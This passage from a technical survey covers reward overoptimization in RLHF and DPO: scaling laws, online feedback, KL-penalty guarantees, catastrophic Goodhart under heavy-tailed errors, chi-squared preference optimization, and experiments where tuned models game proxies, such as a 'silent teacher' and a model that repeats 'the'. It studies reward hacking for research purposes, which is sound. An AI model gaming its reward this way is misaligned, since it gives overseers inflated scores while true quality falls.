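DPO has no separate reward model, so it might seem to have nothing to overoptimize. But it fits $\beta \log w_\theta$ to the comparisons, and this quantity serves as an implicit reward with errors of its own. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the margin $m$ from DPO's loss, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log ratios, but with different losses:

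| Method | Loss | Effect of a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | The loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - m)$ | The loss stays at zero |
| IPO | $(m - 1)^2$ | The loss rises again |

They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

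Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs, especially those with a small $\beta$, reached their best win rate after only 25% of the training data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept increasing. Repeated training on the same pairs can't be the cause of this early decline, because every pair is new to the model during the first pass through a dataset.

The smallest model drifted furthest and started to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO was affected least, as one would expect from a loss that penalizes overshooting, and showed little or no decline with the largest model.

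Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to their results, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in $d$, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of Gao's two formulas is better. Neither can hold at very large distances, because both eventually give negative win rates, which are impossible.

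Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons during training had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics were little help in predicting the decline. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimization. Length did influence the models, though, and it explained more of the variation in the log density ratio in weaker models than in stronger ones.

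Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the probabilities of unrated responses, which the comparisons leave undetermined. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network that generated sequences of three possible actions, using a single comparison between two sequences. With all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and both rated sequences became less likely.

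### Fresh responses from the tuned model

Training can use new responses from the tuned model to measure KL divergence without judging the responses, to get scores from an existing proxy, or to collect new judgments from people.

Tang and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a proxy score a model's new outputs. They used the IPO loss both offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, and online, on pairs the current model had just generated. A proxy preference model trained on the same fixed comparisons labeled the new pairs, so the online method received no extra information from the gold model. The tuned models and proxies had 770 million parameters, and the gold model had 11 billion.

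On all four datasets, performance rose and then fell with both methods. But online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online.

Wider coverage alone does not seem to explain the advantage of online training on most of the datasets that Tang and colleagues tested. They saved every pair from an online run, which includes responses from many versions of the model, then shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. This brought little improvement on three of the four datasets, although training on the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. On the fourth, a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, shuffled data came close to online performance. Light shuffling did no harm at first, so the pairs apparently need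 to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the current one.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Offline training on pairs written by a very good model that had finished online training improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs close to what the starting model would write worked better.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason why sampling from the model helps. Suppose that the learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. They prove that the tuned model falls short of the best achievable value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

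$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the largest density ratio that any allowed model can reach. For DPO, $C$ has to cover every model that the network can represent. For RLHF, it only has to cover models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

The limit comes from a short argument. The RLHF optimum must score at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. So $\beta$ times the optimum's KL divergence can't exceed its gain in average learned reward. If learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, this gives

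$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

DPO has no such limit, because it never samples from the tuned model. The contrast depends partly on Song and colleagues bounding the reward model's output but not DPO's implicit reward, which favours RLHF. They justify this by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the tuned model's own responses, without any new judgments. These are the results for summarization, averaged over three runs:

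| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, and DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, another chat test, HyPO kept the original model's score of 8.1, while DPO lowered it to 7.75.

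The table compares finished models at different KL divergences. DPO's win rate can fall as the divergence grows, so a DPO run that stopped earlier might have done as well as HyPO. The results show that limiting the tuned model's drift helps, but not that HyPO gives better models at the same divergence. They therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty brought no benefit beyond early stopping.

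### Fresh comparisons

New judgments can correct the reward itself. The tuned model learns to give the responses that a proxy overrates most, so new comparisons between its responses concentrate on the errors that most affect tuning. In the toy case, D appears in about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the reference model, but in about 370 of 1,000 from the model tuned at $\beta = 1$. Judges who go by the true rewards would prefer C to D 88% of the time, and the standard error of D's reward would fall from about 0.5 to 0.13. With the corrected reward, tuning at $\beta = 0.5$ would give an average true reward of 1.56 instead of 0.32.

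*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for DPO. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits a new model to those labels, still measuring ratios against the original reference model. A better model generates more informative pairs, which lead to a better model in the next round.

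To get within $\epsilon$ of the target model's parameters, they find that the two approaches need roughly

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

comparisons. Here $C$ measures how badly the reference model's responses cover the target, and $R$ limits how far away the target's parameters can be. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and leaving out constants, that is a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. On-policy training still has to pay for poor coverage in its first round, but it avoids multiplying that cost by $1/\epsilon^2$.

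The proof covers a simple class of models and assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that their labels reflect true preferences. If a flawed judge supplies the labels, the model converges to that judge's preferences instead, including the errors. In experiments on real language models, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and kept improving from round to round.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate how much repeated feedback would help. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, and train a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

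$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

The improvement over a single round is $b\,d\log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Later experience fits this pattern at least loosely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

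### Which findings hold for newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 repeated the gold-reward design with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of the number of comparisons, for which Gao's results had shown no clean pattern. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each one, using up to 8,192 responses.

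The peak gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. It worked about as well when best-of-n was replaced with the exponential reweighting that is the target of KL-penalized training. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because $\log M$ fit the smallest proxy almost as well.

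Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, no method can gain much more than the best of those. A KL divergence of $K$ imposes a similar limit, because it allows about as much selection as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. Together these give

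$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

This agrees with Gao's finding that the gold score at first grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. It also suggests that the KL divergence $K$ should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing it by only about 2.3. But in this model a comparison gives no information about other responses, whereas a real reward model generalizes. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted existing samples instead of training a language model, so they didn't test what happens when training departs from the formula.

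In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on creative writing. Their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two stories by generating text. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes labelled the proxies' training data. The tuned models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO, with a fixed proxy judging new pairs of stories at every step.

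Online sampling doesn't prevent overoptimization when the judge stays the same. Even with new pairs at every step, the gold rating fell in many runs. One 4-billion-parameter model, trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, its best version would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one.

Larger proxies again gave better results, even when they were larger than the model being tuned. With reasoning judges, the tuned model with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion peaked around step 320, and the smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found almost no difference between tuned models of different sizes, but they measured distance by KL divergence. A larger model might cover the same distance in fewer steps, so the two results don't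 necessarily conflict.

Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 in these experiments. The corresponding KL divergences were only about 0.06 and 0.9, so the strongly penalized models had probably not moved far enough to benefit much from tuning. This is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping, but it doesn't mean that such a small $\beta$ would be safe in a longer run.

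The study also supports the earlier finding that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons poorly predicts how well a proxy works in training. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges at every size, but verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

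That last result may partly reflect the choice of gold model, which was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs from both kinds of training, it chose the outputs from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. The gold rating also did not reflect an obvious defect. At the peak of one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the model's stories opened with the same line.

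## What a KL penalty guarantees and where it fails

The usual argument for a KL penalty is that it keeps the tuned model's outputs close to text like the reward model's training data, where the scores should be most reliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers some support for this. With an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty produced a much better model than training without it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that an unpenalized run stopped earlier might have done as well. In the 2025 paper, after the reward model was trained further to be pessimistic, leaving out the penalty worked better.

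### What a small divergence guarantees

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains what a limit on the KL divergence can guarantee. Take any quantity $g$ whose extreme values are no more common under the reference model than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then for every tuned model,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

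Here $g$ can be the proxy reward, the true reward or the error $\epsilon = \hat r - r$. If the error has $\sigma = 0.5$, a KL divergence of 2 can change its average by at most 1, and a divergence of 8 by at most 2. The gain in proxy reward can't exceed the gain in true reward by more than that, whatever algorithm did the training. But the inequality doesn't guarantee any gain in true reward. If the proxy rose by 0.8 at a divergence of 2, the whole gain could be error.

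*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the ideal tuned model's gain on the proxy depends on the sum of the KL divergences between the tuned and base models in both directions. The gain is exactly $\beta$ times this sum under the closed-form solution. In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.68 and 0.45, so the gain is 1.13.

If the error is also independent of the true reward, more optimization helps. Reweighting leaves the two independent, so the covariance between true and proxy reward is just the variance of the true reward, and the average true reward can't fall as $\beta$ shrinks. For example, if the true reward $r$ and the error $\epsilon$ are both standard normal, setting $\beta = 0.5$ raises the average proxy reward by 4 and the average true reward by 2, at a KL divergence of 4. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 doubles both gains.

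### Light and heavy tails

This argument breaks down if extreme errors are too common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx}\,P(\hat r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0,$$

which means that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. Lognormal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. If the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, a reward above 100 has a probability of about 4 in $10^{44}$. If it is $x^{-3}$, the probability is one in a million.

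Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some tuned model stays within the limit while its average proxy reward exceeds the target. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference model, limiting the KL divergence also limits its average, which approaches the reference model's value as the divergence goes to zero.

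If the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some tuned models have an enormous average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but no more true reward than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Here "catastrophic" means that optimization has achieved nothing, and the model needn't be dangerous. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that if the true reward is also heavy-tailed, for instance because of very rare disasters, its average could move in either direction by any amount, and even go to minus infinity.

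If the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward under the optimal model provably grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. Strictly, this requires tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. With an exponential tail, the normalizer $Z$ is infinite once $\beta$ is small enough, so no optimal model exists.

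### How to get a high average at almost no cost

The proof for heavy tails constructs the bad model explicitly. Shift the rewards so that the reference model's average is zero, pick a high threshold $t$ and a constant $c$, and let $p$ be the reference model's chance of a reward above $t$. Multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by one factor, so that together they get probability $q = c/t$. Multiply the rest by another factor, so that they get $1 - q$. Responses above the threshold contribute at least $q \times t = c$ to the average, and the divergence is

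$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The second term goes to zero as $t$ grows. The first is at most $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{p}$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this bound goes to zero too.

With $c = 10$, the construction raises the average reward by about 15 if the reference model's reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ (for $x$ above 1), and by 10 if that probability is $e^{-x}$.

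| Threshold $t$ | Tuned probability above $t$ | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, moving probability further out doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain in the proxy's average. Raising that average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6. With the power law, the required divergence falls almost to zero. If true quality runs from 0 to 1, the model in the third row can't have changed average quality by more than about 0.001, although it raised the proxy's average by 15.

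The argument carries over to language models because the construction changes a response's probability based only on its reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two models equals the divergence between their reward distributions. A sufficiently flexible network can represent any distribution over responses as a chain of next-token probabilities.

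Such a model would be hard to detect. The model in the third row behaves almost exactly like the reference model in 999 answers out of 1,000, so a test of 1,000 answers would have about a 37% chance of including none of the extreme ones.

### Other models that score well

With a heavy-tailed proxy, the penalized objective has no maximum at any $\beta$, because $Z$ is infinite. The construction gives one family of models with arbitrarily high scores, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that there are others. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true reward might also rise.

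A real language model has finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and an optimal model exists. If the power law in the example stopped at a reward of one million, the optimal model at $\beta = 1$ would give nearly all its probability to responses within a few points of the maximum, at a divergence of about 53. A penalty of 53 is tiny compared with a reward of a million. In practice, the greater danger is therefore that the penalty is too small to matter, rather than that the model exploits the reward at almost no divergence.

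The low-divergence solutions matter more when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, as some early RLHF work did. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end up near its starting level then, because any divergence used to improve answers could have raised the proxy reward more if used elsewhere. In the power-law example, a divergence of 1 can give rewards above a million a 2.7% probability, which adds about 40,000 to the average reward. If true quality followed a standard normal distribution, the same divergence could raise its average by at most 1.4.

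Kwa and colleagues also tested this in training. They used a reward model based on Pythia 1B as the true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They then used PPO to train Pythia 1B on the sum, with a penalty that adjusted itself towards a KL target of 0.5. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later, its answers were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such solutions when the error is extreme enough. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

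### Selecting for a high reward

The same division between light and heavy tails appears without any KL divergence. Suppose that we keep only responses whose proxy reward is at least $t$, and that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid r + \epsilon \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[r].$$

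If the error has a heavy tail, very strict selection gives no higher average true reward than no selection. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail, which the common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

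This happens because a very high score, which is the sum of true quality and error, usually comes from just one of the two. If true quality is standard normal and the probability that the error exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-3}$ for large $x$, a response scoring above 100 almost certainly has a huge error, and its quality is close to that of a random response. Average quality is about 0.3 among responses scoring above 10 and 0.03 among those scoring above 100.

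Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 samples and a true reward that usually varied twice as much as the error. When the error was normally distributed, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising as n grew. When the error followed a heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t distribution, the true reward peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six cases and then declined. With the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the true reward never rose noticeably.

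### The tails of real reward models

The practical importance of these results depends on the errors of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether the tail was truly heavy. On 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, a more realistic reference model, Starling's scores looked light-tailed.

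Random samples say little about very rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible, using a method designed for attacks on language models. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, and Llama's log-probability for it was −1,339.7. If a tuned model gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama, its divergence would be

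$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35$$

nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Its average reward would rise by only $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$. With the same divergence, a model could restrict itself to the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, the adversarial sequence would need a reward of over 130 to be worth its cost.

This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart for this reward model and this attack, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A light-tailed reward suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it. Other rewards may be different, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists agents rewarded in money, simulators with exploitable physics, and judges who can be manipulated into writing down an enormous number. A bounded reward avoids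 the problem, though for a trading agent the bound would hide the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heavier-tailed proxy rewards by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. When they tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the transformed scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising.

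In a second experiment, with the reward unaltered, a Qwen3 model learned to produce token sequences that scored highly on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which didn't see the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating again rose and then fell. An attack can therefore produce extreme scores that ordinary responses don't reveal. However, the theorem concerns the tail under the reference model, and these scores came from a model that training had already changed.

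### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' results suggest that the two reward models here are light-tailed. Light tails with independent errors should prevent the gold reward from falling, yet Gao and colleagues observed a clear fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved score, such as empty confidence, may also make a response worse. They also mention other explanations, including heavier-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

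Weaker conditions than independence don't suffice. Suppose that true quality is standard normal, and that the proxy is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tails are light, but a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large error. As selection gets stricter, average quality approaches 1, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass.

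"Catastrophic Goodhart" concludes that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards. That seems right, although when reward errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence is still guaranteed to limit how much they inflate the proxy reward, even if they aren't independent of the true reward.

### A reference model that only predicts a trusted agent

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, which occurs even if the reward has an upper limit. The KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to a base model, which only predicts what people write. This is less reassuring than staying close to a trusted person's behaviour, because a careful predictor hedges in unfamiliar situations by giving some probability to many different continuations.

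Suppose that a trusted assistant would never delete a user's files, and that a predictor of its behavior gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000 in some new situation. The prediction is excellent, because the KL divergence that prediction training minimizes, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{assistant} \,\|\, \text{predictor})$, is only 0.001 nats. A tuned model that always deletes the files has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the predictor but an infinite divergence from the assistant, so keeping a tuned model close to the predictor doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the assistant.

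The main theorem makes this precise for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that mixes all computable predictors and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its program in bits. Any program that has predicted the trusted agent well can be modified by adding a clause that makes it act to get nearly the highest possible reward once some event $E$ has happened. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the modified program starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.

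When $E$ happens, the predictor therefore assigns a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to reward-seeking behaviour. A tuned model that switches to this behaviour has a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, however long the behaviour continues. Most of the divergence comes at the switch. After a few such actions, the predictor assigns high probability to more of them, so continuing adds almost no divergence.

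More training data helps surprisingly little. As the data comes to include more simple events, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and the size of $\Delta$ matters. A clause of 500 bits would add about 350 nats to the divergence, far more than the entire divergence of a typical tuned response. For an agent that writes thousands of responses, though, 350 nats in total is small. The conclusion is also worrying only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find it.

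### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. Mixtral generated the student's side of a conversation, and a tuned agent generated the teacher's. A small sentiment model rewarded the agent for positive replies from the student. The agent had a strict KL budget for each 256-token episode, rather than a KL penalty, measured against Mixtral's own continuation of the teacher's part.

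With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges left room for more of these rewards, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in extra ones. The first few silences used much of the budget, after which Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

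When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts, it preferred the untuned model's teaching to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time. Lengthening the episodes while keeping the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, and at 20 nats the share of empty replies rose. A small average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, since 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 per token.

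The experiment supports the claim that a tuned model can push a predictor into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. It is weaker evidence that the people whose text Mixtral learned from would rarely produce that pattern. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations (about $e^{-10}$) would contain such a silent teacher, but this is a guess, and web text contains plenty of broken and repetitive transcripts. They also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the theory's step from optimality to simplicity.

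One proposed remedy keeps the KL constraint but uses a pessimistic imitator of a trusted agent as the reference model. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the agent gives it. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the agent is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates the probability of an action, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the agent. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model, and a human must be available to help when asked.

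### Rare responses with very large ratios

Both arguments exploit the same property of KL divergence: it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. The formula from the construction gives the largest probability $q$ that a tuned model can give to a set of responses with probability $p$ under the reference model. With a divergence of 1 on that prompt:

| Reference probability $p$ | Largest tuned probability $q$ | Density ratio |
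|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 4.3% | $4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| $10^{-24}$ | 2.0% | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |

Lowering a response's reference probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only about halves the maximum probability that the KL limit allows it in the tuned model. At a divergence of 27, the lowest that Song and colleagues reported for their tuned Pythia models, a response with a reference probability of 2 in a trillion could become the model's only answer to a prompt.

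A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is very weak evidence of its accuracy in such cases. The model in the first row has a coverage coefficient of about 9,000. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.1, its average error on the tuned model's responses could be as large as 9.5.

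## Stronger limits on the density ratio

A penalty or hard cap on the density ratio itself stops rare responses from getting the enormous ratios that a KL limit allows. Both also hold back good rare responses, so it matters how much improvement they prevent.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues change one function in DPO's loss. Where DPO has $\log w$, their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), has $w + \log w$:

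$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(w_\theta(y_c \mid x)) - \beta\,\phi(w_\theta(y_r \mid x))\big)\Big], \qquad \phi(w) = w + \log w.$$

They also clip the difference inside $\sigma$ to between $-2R$ and $2R$, where true rewards run from 0 to $R$.

When a ratio is far below 1, the logarithm dominates and the loss behaves like DPO's, while above 1 the new term dominates. Suppose judges prefer one response 80% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. Both methods then need a gap of $\log 4 / 0.1$, or 13.9, between the two responses' values. If the rejected response keeps a ratio of 1, DPO has to make the chosen one about a million times as likely as it was under the base model, while χPO has to make it only 12 times as likely.

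The function comes from an objective with two penalties, $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence and $\beta$ times the KL divergence. At its optimum,

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(w^*(y \mid x) + \log w^*(y \mid x)\big) + \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

and the constant cancels between two responses, as it does in DPO. The KL term is there for a technical reason. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the ideal ratio is $\max(0, (r - \lambda)/\beta)$ for some threshold $\lambda$, so every response with a reward below $\lambda$ gets zero probability and its ratio no longer determines its reward. Even a very small weight on the KL term fixes this without changing the guarantee.

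The largest possible ratio follows from the same equation. Ratios average 1 under the reference model, so at least one response has $w \le 1$ and therefore $\phi(w) \le 1$. No other response's reward is more than $R$ higher, so $\phi(w) \le 1 + R/\beta$ for all of them. When $w$ is above 1 its logarithm is positive, which leaves

$$w^*(y \mid x) \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With KL alone, the same argument gives $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are 11 and about 22,000.

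In the toy case at $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal χPO ratios for A, B, C and D are 0.47, 1.4, 2.7 and 5.9. D rises from 1% to about 6%, where KL gave it 79%, and the average true reward is about 0.90 instead of 0.32. Here are the two targets at other values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Probability of D, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of D, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
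| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.12 |

Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ favors χPO, since its objective adds a second penalty to the full KL penalty. But χPO also does better when each method uses its best $\beta$ (about 1.39 versus 0.82). It still overoptimizes eventually, as the last row shows.

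### How far a reward model's accuracy carries over

The case for chi-squared rests on the earlier bound on a reward model's average error after tuning. With $e = \hat r - r$ for the error and $\varepsilon^2$ for its mean square on the reference model's responses, the bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|e|] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,|e|] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} = \sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}.$$

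The two sides are equal when the error is proportional to the density ratio. So if we know only the errors' mean square, the coverage coefficient (one plus twice the chi-squared divergence) determines the worst damage they can do. Unlike Mroueh's KL bound, this one doesn't require light-tailed errors. The heavy-tail construction that reached a huge proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.02 has a coverage coefficient of about a million.

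Applied to gains over the reference model, the same inequality puts a floor under the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] - \beta\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

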